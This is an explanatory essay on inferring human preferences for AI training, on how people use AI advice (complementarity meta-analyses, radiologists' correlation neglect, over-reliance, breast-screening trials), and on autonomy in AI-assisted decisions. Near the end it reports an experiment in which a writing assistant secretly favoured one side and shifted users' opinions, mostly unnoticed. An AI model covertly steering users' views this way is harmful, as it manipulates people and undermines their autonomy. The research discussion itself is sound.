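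The paper also argues that the correct explanation is more complicated than these absurd ones. This part is a conjecture, because it depends on which explanation people would consider reasonable. One piece of evidence is that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's problem in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

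Asking the man what he wants does not solve the problem in principle, because his answer is also behaviour. If he always achieved the opposite of his aims, he would also give the wrong answer.

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what roughly counts as rational. Software needs such assumptions too, and its designers have to supply them. No designer would assume that patients want to die and consistently fail at it. But a man who keeps missing his blood tests might dislike hospitals enough to accept the risk, or he might want the tests and keep putting them off. A tool should respond differently in the two cases, and his attendance record may not show which is true.

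### Correcting for human error

Some researchers fit a model of people's biases together with a model of their goals. Suppose the man books a blood test every three months and always cancels the night before. The Boltzmann formula treats each cancellation as a preference or a random slip. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes, could infer that he wants the test but dreads the needle. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that earlier attempts to learn people's decision procedures from data often worked better when researchers built in known biases.

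Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any list of biases may omit an important one, while a program that must learn the biases without constraints faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. They suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Software should then treat a decision someone has thought about for weeks as better evidence of what they want than a snap judgment. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It allows for mistakes, but it could lead software to infer good reasons for habits people would rather not have.

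Horter and colleagues instead vary β from one judgment to the next. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each human choice, and the software gives a low β to choices that were probably biased, so that they hardly affect the reward model. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student with a history of activism. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A wrong answer to the puzzle would affect the reward model much less than a right one.

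The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases. They trained a small language model on simulated human feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. With β fixed at 1, the model gave the unbiased answer to only 1.8% of the questions in the larger of two datasets, down from 42.4% before this training. The model became more biased than the feedback because a chatbot that maximizes its score gives the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, not just three times out of four. Other fixed values of β also failed. With a varying β, the model gave the unbiased answer to 67.6% of the questions.

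The improvement depended on whether the language model could detect the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 types of bias that the model detected more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The experiment used artificial feedback and questions with an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, whereas a patient's choice of treatment has no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism.

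### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a simple computer game in which a vehicle makes deliveries. Each move subtracts a point, and reaching the destination adds a large bonus. Participants learned the scoring, then chose the route they preferred from each pair of short routes.

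The usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that people choose between routes by comparing the points scored during each one. The main alternative assumes that they compare regret, meaning how far the decisions in each route fall short of the best possible ones. The two models can predict different choices. Suppose a car picks up a coin on one route while driving away from the destination, and on another drives straight toward the destination but stops just short. The first route scores more points, but the second has less regret.

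The researchers tried displaying each route's points or regret, training people to calculate one of these quantities, and rewording the question. In the reworded versions, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to compare points, and asked which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to compare regret.

| Intervention | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended model? | Did software learn the game's goals better? |
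|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Yes for both | Yes for both |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes for both | Regret only; points did worse |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Points only | Yes for both |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Points slightly; regret not clearly | Yes for both |

Displaying the quantity had a clear effect, but it is useful only as a demonstration, because developers would already need to know what people want. The other methods are practical but less reliable. Participants who had learned to calculate regret did not carry that training over to the new game, perhaps because of the greater difficulty concentrating that they reported. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to move people towards a third model moved them significantly towards regret instead.

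The results also suggest developers should reconsider the usual model before retraining people. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people better than the points model fitted trained people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their wants without changing the wants themselves. Their experiment could not fully test whether the wants stayed the same, because it gave everyone the same goal in advance. Outside a game, what people want is harder to separate from how they express it. For example, a patient who learns to compare treatments by expected years of life may start to care more about years of life.

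### Values without a common scale

Even a method that corrected perfectly for people's errors would still rest on the assumption that a person has a complete set of preferences to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that assumption with the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may judge that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. Philosophers call values incommensurable when there is no common scale on which to weigh them.

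If she valued the two countries exactly equally, an extra $100 a year in one of them should make her prefer it. If it does not, no single number for each country can represent her preferences. The Boltzmann formula has to assign numbers anyway, so it would describe her as indifferent or as slightly in favour of one country. A system that maximized her inferred utility might then steer her towards that country before she had formed a preference.

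They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons. Two men might both choose monitoring for prostate cancer, one because he fears incontinence and the other because he is caring for his sick wife and cannot spend time in hospital. If a new treatment became available that carried no risk of incontinence but required a month in hospital, the first man might switch to it, and the second would not. A program that had recorded only their choices would have no basis for predicting this difference.

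Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as safety and independence, weighs these standards against one another as far as possible, and then decides. This weighing can leave some options unranked. The researchers suggest that language models could help represent what words like "independence" mean to people, because they are trained on so much human writing.

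*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that choices reflect addiction, social pressure and fads as well as values. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to her family's expectations, and her choices look the same either way. Economists have tried to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, but deciding which conditions to exclude requires a view of what is good for people, which preferences do not supply. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why. An assistant with such a model might establish that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. This work is still mostly theoretical, as the paper concedes, whereas programmers can already use the Boltzmann formula despite its faults.

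### Easy, hard and transformative choices

How much these objections matter depends on the type of decision. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, distinguishes three types. He assumes a rational user and an AI system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so any limits he finds are not due to human bias or bad software.

In an easy choice, such as which film to watch, a person can in principle rank all the options. Software can save time by predicting the ranking from past choices. The main danger is that it may change tastes instead of predicting them, because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. If a service keeps recommending thrillers, a customer may come to like them, and the service's predictions will then look accurate.

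The philosopher Ruth Chang describes the best options in a hard choice as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a doctor and a philosopher. Chang argues that a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which creates a new reason to choose it. People can also drift into an option without committing to it.

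A person's choices don't show whether she preferred one option, was indifferent, or faced options on a par, where each serves a different kind of value and neither is better in every respect. A woman who commits to tennis when it is on a par with football will choose tennis again next time, just as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis without committing to it, she may play football next week, just as if she were indifferent. Software that treats a commitment as an existing preference may recommend one career to the next user as the better fit, when the decision is still his to make. Villiger suggests that designers program systems to flag possible cases of parity. A chatbot could then help the user think about his reasons without ranking the careers for him.

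A transformative choice leads to an experience that a person cannot properly value in advance, and may also change what he values. The philosopher L. A. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. Villiger notes that major medical decisions are often transformative too. A man who has never been incontinent may not know how bad it would be for him, and he may care less about it after living with it for a year.

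A tool could consult the reports of earlier patients, but Villiger points out that one patient's utilities have no definite meaning on another's scale, because each scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Using death and recovery as fixed points on both scales would assume that each outcome matters equally to both patients. Adding personal data does not solve this, even in programs designed to predict an incapacitated patient's wishes. Such a program might scan a patient's emails for remarks about illness, but it would still need a general rule, learned from other people or from the patient's past choices, to connect those remarks to a life the patient has not yet experienced. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much weight the patient should give to present preferences relative to future ones.

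Villiger concludes that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational. His standard is demanding, because it requires a prediction to rest on the person's own values regarding the new experience. The 74-year-old with prostate cancer may be satisfied with less. If most men like him report that they adapted to incontinence within a year, he has useful evidence, although he cannot know from it how he will feel.

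### Where a simple model is good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for reward functions. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they readily trade quality against price or time against comfort, so a single score can represent their preferences fairly well. A simple score is also easy to learn and to apply to new options, while a complete list of someone's preferences would be too long to store and of little use in situations it didn't cover. If the system performs only one narrow task, a mistake in the score does limited damage.

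RLHF often meets these conditions. People only have to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better, not what would be best for their lives. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that current methods can perform well on many well-specified problems and revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation.

Problems arise when developers use a score outside the task that produced it. The prostate tool could safely learn which appointment times a patient likes from the ones he accepts. If he always takes the earliest appointment at the nearest clinic, it can offer him similar appointments first. But it should not infer that he would choose whichever treatment requires the fewest visits.

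## Do people use machine advice as a rational agent would?

Extra information never makes a rational agent's decisions worse on average, and if she knows that an AI is more accurate than she is, she can copy its answers. If people behaved this way, a person with an AI's advice would do at least as well as the better of the two working alone. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of comparisons, and on average people with AI advice did worse than that.

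### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code, so the researchers put the results on a common scale by dividing each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary.

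People working with AI scored 0.64 higher on this scale than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Someone who cared only about performance would have done better, on average, to let the stronger of the two work alone.

Results depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One team of researchers used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

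| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they examined, the person made the final decision. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can match the AI only by deferring to it almost every time, which few people do.

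The loss from combining people and AI was clearest when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Most of these experiments predate the spread of chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the pattern matches their earlier result, which came from almost entirely different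 studies. People with AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, but it uses "synergy" to mean an improvement over the person alone, which is an easier standard to meet. Its most interesting result is that people improved even with help from a weak model that scored below the typical person. This suggests real complementarity and fits the earlier finding that human-AI combinations gain when the person is the stronger of the two.

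The experiments may also be an unfair test of people, because a rational agent needs to know how reliable an adviser is, and most participants had little chance to find out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback.

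Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. Human-AI combinations scored about 0.30 above the better of the human or AI alone when people got both explanations and feedback, but 0.31 below it when they got explanations but no feedback. The first estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no gain, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Still, the result fits Hullman and colleagues' complaint that many experiments leave even a rational agent unable to find the right answer.

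### Radiologists and correlation neglect

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on 324 past cases. The researchers always showed the radiologists a chest X-ray, and varied whether they also showed them the patient's clinical history and an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five senior specialists.

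The AI used only the image, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Their accuracy did improve when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked.

That average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The AI improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure and reduced it among those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. A chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

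Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The first was giving the AI too little weight. A rational agent would give a weight of 1 to both their own information and the AI's prediction, but the radiologists gave them weights of 0.88 and 0.26. At that weight, an AI prediction that should multiply a radiologist's estimated odds of disease by 16 would only about double them.

But underweighting the advice cannot explain why it did harm. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, still does better than if she had not adjusted it. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, when both came from the same X-ray. When this error leads people to count shared evidence twice, it is called correlation neglect. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann had already demonstrated it in laboratory experiments.

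Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive, and this result is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). The doctor multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 4 to 4, or 50%. An AI report then also points to the disease, but it is based only on the same test, so it shouldn't change her estimate. If she treats it as a second, independent test, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

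Both errors can occur together. If she gave the AI report a weight of 0.26, she would multiply the odds by about 1.4 instead of 4 and reach 59%. That weight is too low if the report is new evidence and too high if it only repeats evidence she already has.

Correlation neglect can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients, a doctor puts one patient's probability at 60% after reading an X-ray, and an AI estimates 40% from the same image. The AI's lower estimate is usually a reason for her to lower her own. But 40% is above the 20% base rate, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to 80%. Agarwal and colleagues observed a pattern like this. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own on average, whereas a rational agent would have lowered its estimate.

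The radiologists may have reasoned badly, or they may have reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. If the mistaken idea was the problem, telling users which evidence an AI has used might help more than training them in probability.

Improving the AI may not solve the problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a person and an AI drawing on the same pool of sources. As the AI learns from more of that pool, the share of its information that the person already has stays roughly constant. If the overlap is large enough, informative advice can make decisions worse, so designers have to consider when to withhold advice or automate the decision.

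Radiologists change how they use AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year this fell to 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The increased agreement does not necessarily mean that their judgment improved, and patients' death rates did not change.

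### From algorithm aversion to over-reliance

Early research gave as much attention to people who used machines too little as to people who relied on them too much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this distinction to a 1997 paper on automation by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen a program make mistakes often avoided it, even when it forecast better than they did. Four years later, Jennifer Logg and her colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

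Chatbots have shifted attention towards over-reliance because they produce a fluent answer to almost any question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether people with access to such answers still admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the study's language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

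In the first two experiments, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

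| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The third experiment also measured confidence. Without payment, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI were correct about a third as often.

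Payment helped somewhat. Paid participants asked for the AI's advice less often and, when they had access to it, gave more correct answers. In the fourth and fifth experiments, those with AI also said "I don't know" more often when paid. But AI access reduced these responses by about as much with payment as without. Judging from the averages in the third experiment, paid participants lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about 1 cent without it, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

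Following the AI's advice could have been sensible delegation, because participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to believe it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue otherwise, on the grounds that the advice was usually wrong. Under the payment scheme, a rational agent answers whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 74, so answering mostly made sense given their mistaken belief in the AI's advice.

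Some of that belief is harder to defend. Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted wrong answers from the AI when they already had the right answer or could have worked it out.

The experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice but don't measure how often they receive it. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. With an AI like that, giving up the answer might be an improvement.

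### A success in breast screening

MASAI, a large Swedish trial, shows that AI can improve expert decisions outside the laboratory. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, 2026). The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

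*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading for radiologists in the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

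The trial does not show that radiologists weigh advice as a rational agent would. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it could not measure complementarity. It also combined advice with a division of labour, using the software's score to assign the second radiologist to the examinations most likely to contain cancer. This division could work even if neither radiologist knew how much weight to give the software's opinion. The trial cannot separate the two effects, but the division of labour is a plausible reason for the trial's success, given the results in *AutoAnalysis*.

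### Designing for limited attention

People who over-rely on machine advice are not necessarily careless. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they may accept an answer when checking it would take more effort than they can spare. If so, general warnings to be careful will achieve little. Designers who assume bounded rationality instead change what users see and when, for example by displaying uncertainty or adding a delay.

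A common proposal is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice. A doctor who has written down her own estimate has to notice when the AI disagrees. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested this and similar designs, known as cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when they simply received its advice with an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

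One version, used in breast screening, does not depend on one person's willpower. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading.

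Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice does not necessarily prevent correlation neglect. Some of the evidence for double counting in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment comes from 35 radiologists who read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. Recording a first estimate preserves what the doctor thought, but she cannot tell from it which of her reasons the AI has already used.

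Evidence on remedies is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used a multi-step procedure, often because researchers need a person's first answer to see whether the advice changed it. Many studies of over-reliance therefore already include the best-known remedy, having people answer before they see the advice, and some participants still over-rely. Nearly all the studies tested novices.

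Explanations have a similar record. They made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that explanations help when people can learn from feedback which ones to believe. People can get this feedback when they classify images whose correct labels are already known. But a urologist who recommends monitoring for a 74-year-old with prostate cancer may wait ten years to learn the outcome, and will never learn what surgery would have done.

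### Is "appropriate reliance" a coherent target?

Most of these remedies aim at appropriate reliance, which researchers usually define as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Under this definition, a person relies too much on AI whenever she follows advice that turns out to be wrong.

That standard can classify good decisions as over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. If she cannot do better than 90% herself, her best policy is to follow it every time, but by this definition she over-relies in one case out of ten. Raees and Papangelis accept this consequence, arguing that always following a highly accurate system is inappropriate because the user is merely complying. However, a rational agent in the doctor's position would also follow the AI every time.

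Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers. A doctor therefore cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her.

The target becomes coherent if it is based on what a person could have known. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* sets the target at how often a rational agent with the same information would side with the AI. By that standard, the doctor who always follows the 90% system relies on it exactly as much as she should. This target is harder to measure, because researchers have to work out what her information was worth.

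A second criticism is that even perfect reliance is too narrow a goal. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a person who only chooses between her own answer and the AI's cannot achieve complementarity, however well she chooses. The proof depends on an unusually strict benchmark, an imaginary judge who always knows which answer is better.

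Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same ten cases. The doctor is right about the first eight, and the AI is right about the third to the ninth. If she picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, she would get nine right, which beats her own eight and the AI's seven. The usual standard counts this as complementarity. An imaginary judge who always chose perfectly between the two answers would also get nine, so the doctor could not beat the judge by choosing between them. Since no hospital can employ such a judge, the usual standard is a better guide to whether the AI is worth having.

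The theorem does draw attention to a third option, combining the answers. If a doctor expects a patient to live 10 months, an AI predicts 20 and he lives 15, the average is exactly right, while each forecast is off by five months. With probabilities, the best combination may lie outside the range of the two opinions. In the earlier example, if the doctor and the AI had each seen a different positive test, both would estimate 50%, but their combined estimate should be 80%. Moving to 80% would be a mistake if they had seen the same test. A measure of reliance that records only whose answer the doctor adopted would not capture this kind of combination.

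Ferrario, Facchini and Durán also object that complementarity ignores everything except relative accuracy. A poor doctor and a poor AI achieve it if together they are slightly more accurate than either alone, and a tiny gain counts even if it doubles the time each case takes. They would keep the measure as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, to be considered alongside the resources it takes and the standards of the profession. A patient could then reasonably give some weight to evidence that doctors using a particular tool had outperformed both unaided doctors and the tool alone.

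## When is a decision made with AI still one's own?

A patient could receive the treatment that suits him best and still have grounds for complaint if nobody consulted him, or if he agreed only because of how a program worded the options. The rational-agent model cannot account for this complaint because it evaluates a decision by its expected results. Autonomy, or self-government, also depends on whether he was able to make the decision and whether the values behind it were his own.

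### From Kant to informed consent

In 1785 Immanuel Kant described an autonomous will as one that gives laws to itself. For Kant, a person acts autonomously when she follows principles that her own reason can accept as laws for everyone. She does not act autonomously when she merely obeys an authority or gives in to a craving. This standard is stricter than the modern idea of personal autonomy, since choosing a treatment simply because one wants it would not meet it. Later writers kept Kant's view that people have the standing to direct their own conduct, and that others must respect this even when steering them could produce a better result.

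John Stuart Mill came closer to the modern idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought competent adults should choose their own way of life as long as they do not harm others, partly because they usually know their own circumstances best and partly because choosing exercises their judgment. He conceded that someone who let others choose for him might end up on a good path, but doubted such a person's worth as a human being. He wrote that a person whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine.

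Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on the person's desires about it. An addict who takes a drug but wishes he didn't want it acts on a desire he rejects, unlike an addict who is glad to want it. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them. Critics replied that approval of a desire is just another desire, and that a manipulator could plant the approval too. Dworkin therefore also required that the reflection be free of manipulation.

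Medicine turned these ideas into a procedure. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1914 that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body. Under the modern doctrine of informed consent, doctors must explain the options and their risks, and a patient's agreement is valid only if he has the capacity to decide, understands the information and agrees freely. The right covers choices that doctors think are terrible. In an English case of 1993, a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused the amputation of a gangrenous leg, although his surgeon gave him at most a 15% chance of surviving without it. He survived, but the court upheld his refusal because it found that he understood the decision.

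Autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, and consent can fail for lack of either. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines competence as the mental capacities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. A man who does not understand what radiotherapy does cannot use the choice to pursue his goals, however genuine they are. Authenticity means that a person's motives and values are truly their own. If the man understands the treatment but agrees because his son has frightened him into it, he is pursuing someone else's goals.

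### Respecting autonomy and satisfying preferences

Suppose a program correctly predicts that the 74-year-old with prostate cancer would choose monitoring, and books his blood tests without asking him. He gets what he wants, but he has not decided anything. A doctor who talked him through the options would respect his autonomy more, even if he made a choice that he later liked less.

The difference grows over time, because people have some say in what they come to want. Michael Schrage argues, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can lock them into being that person. For example, an assistant that has learned that a woman always declines evening invitations might keep declining them after she decides to become more sociable.

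Preference-based theories also have trouble with people who break the axioms. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that if choosing consistently is what makes someone an agent, then a person who chooses inconsistently is hardly an agent and has no autonomy to respect. The standard for informed consent is much lower, so a patient whose answers to Allais's two questions violate the axioms can still refuse an operation.

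Respect for autonomy is compatible with delegation. Buijsman and colleagues grant that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost little if he now produces better software with AI. Giving up control of a small task can leave a person with more control over larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people who lose control over their decisions and values.

### How decision support can weaken autonomy

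Unlike most tools, AI systems usually give no sign when they are failing. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to pause an MRI scan when the patient breathes at the wrong moment. AI systems become less reliable on cases unlike their training data, but a user often can't tell that a case is unusual, and the system can report high confidence even when it is wrong.

Buijsman and colleagues treat this as a loss of competence because it interferes with metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Doubt normally prompts people to slow down and check. If a doctor wants to spare her patients needless surgery but gets a fluent, wrong forecast, she may work against her own aim while feeling that all is well. The argument is sound but incomplete, because unaided doctors often lack signs that they are wrong too. The urologist who waits ten years to learn whether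 monitoring a patient was right gets no such sign from his own judgment. Software reduces his competence only if it makes him worse at noticing mistakes.

AI support can threaten a decision-maker's authenticity immediately or gradually. A hiring manager committed to fairness may unknowingly act against her own values by using a biased filter to cut 250 applicants to a shortlist of five or six. Over time, her values themselves may change. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They think such changes are harder to repair than lost competence. Removing the software may restore a skill, but a person whose values have shifted no longer has the old ones by which to judge the new ones.

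In one experiment, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making the same errors as the AI after the researchers took it away. In another, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. They tended to argue that side and to agree with it when asked afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted their opinion.

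These results show that AI's influence can continue after its help ends and can go unnoticed. They are weaker evidence that AI changes people's values. The first experiment measured mistakes about images, the second measured an opinion on a single topic, and both tested people soon after they had used the AI. Buijsman and colleagues also set the condition that a person could not have noticed the bias, and failing to notice it does not prove that.

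### Roles, warnings and friction

Their first remedy is to stop using people mainly to correct machines. Machines' errors are rare and hard to see, so people's attention drifts. Drivers who trust a self-driving system more take longer to react. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. Drivers reacted as fast as usual when they steered for themselves while the car nudged the wheel and changed the pressure in the pedal. In ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists never saw the AI's result, one radiologist and the AI together detected cancer better than two radiologists.

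Where people have to work with a system's output, designers can build in what philosophers call defeaters, pieces of information that give a user reason to doubt a conclusion. Software could warn a doctor that her patient is unlike anyone in the training data, or flag facts the system ignores. NarxCare, an American program that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, includes painkillers bought for pets in its estimate, so it would help to tell doctors when a vet wrote the prescription. But a warning is of little use if doctors can't safely act on it, and those who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and even losing their licences.

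Buijsman and colleagues propose supporting authenticity with "positive friction", small obstacles that make people stop and reflect on what they value. A treatment tool might ask the man to write down what he fears most before it ranks anything. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well this works. The experiment on cognitive forcing is a reason for caution, since people disliked the designs that worked best.

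They also want systems to adapt to each user's values, so that the software changes instead of the person. This would help people whose values current chatbots represent badly, often people outside the West. It could also lead to the trap Schrage describes, in which an assistant preserves the values someone is trying to outgrow.

### The dispute over nudging

Long before chatbots, governments and employers influenced people's choices by how they presented the options. A nudge, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008, changes what people tend to do without removing any option. For example, an employer can enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out.

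Sunstein argues that general objections to nudging fail. Every form has a default and every list has an order, so influence is inevitable. Many nudges also make people's lives better by their own standards. But he rules out nudges with illegitimate aims, and thinks officials should be open about what they do and avoid manipulation.

Koralus replies that even if some influence is inevitable, deliberate influence is not. Sunstein counts even a sunny day as part of the "architecture" of people's choices. Old cities have layouts that nobody planned, but a planner must still justify a new road. Similarly, the makers of a treatment tool have to list surgery somewhere, but listing it first because a hospital earns more from operations is a choice.

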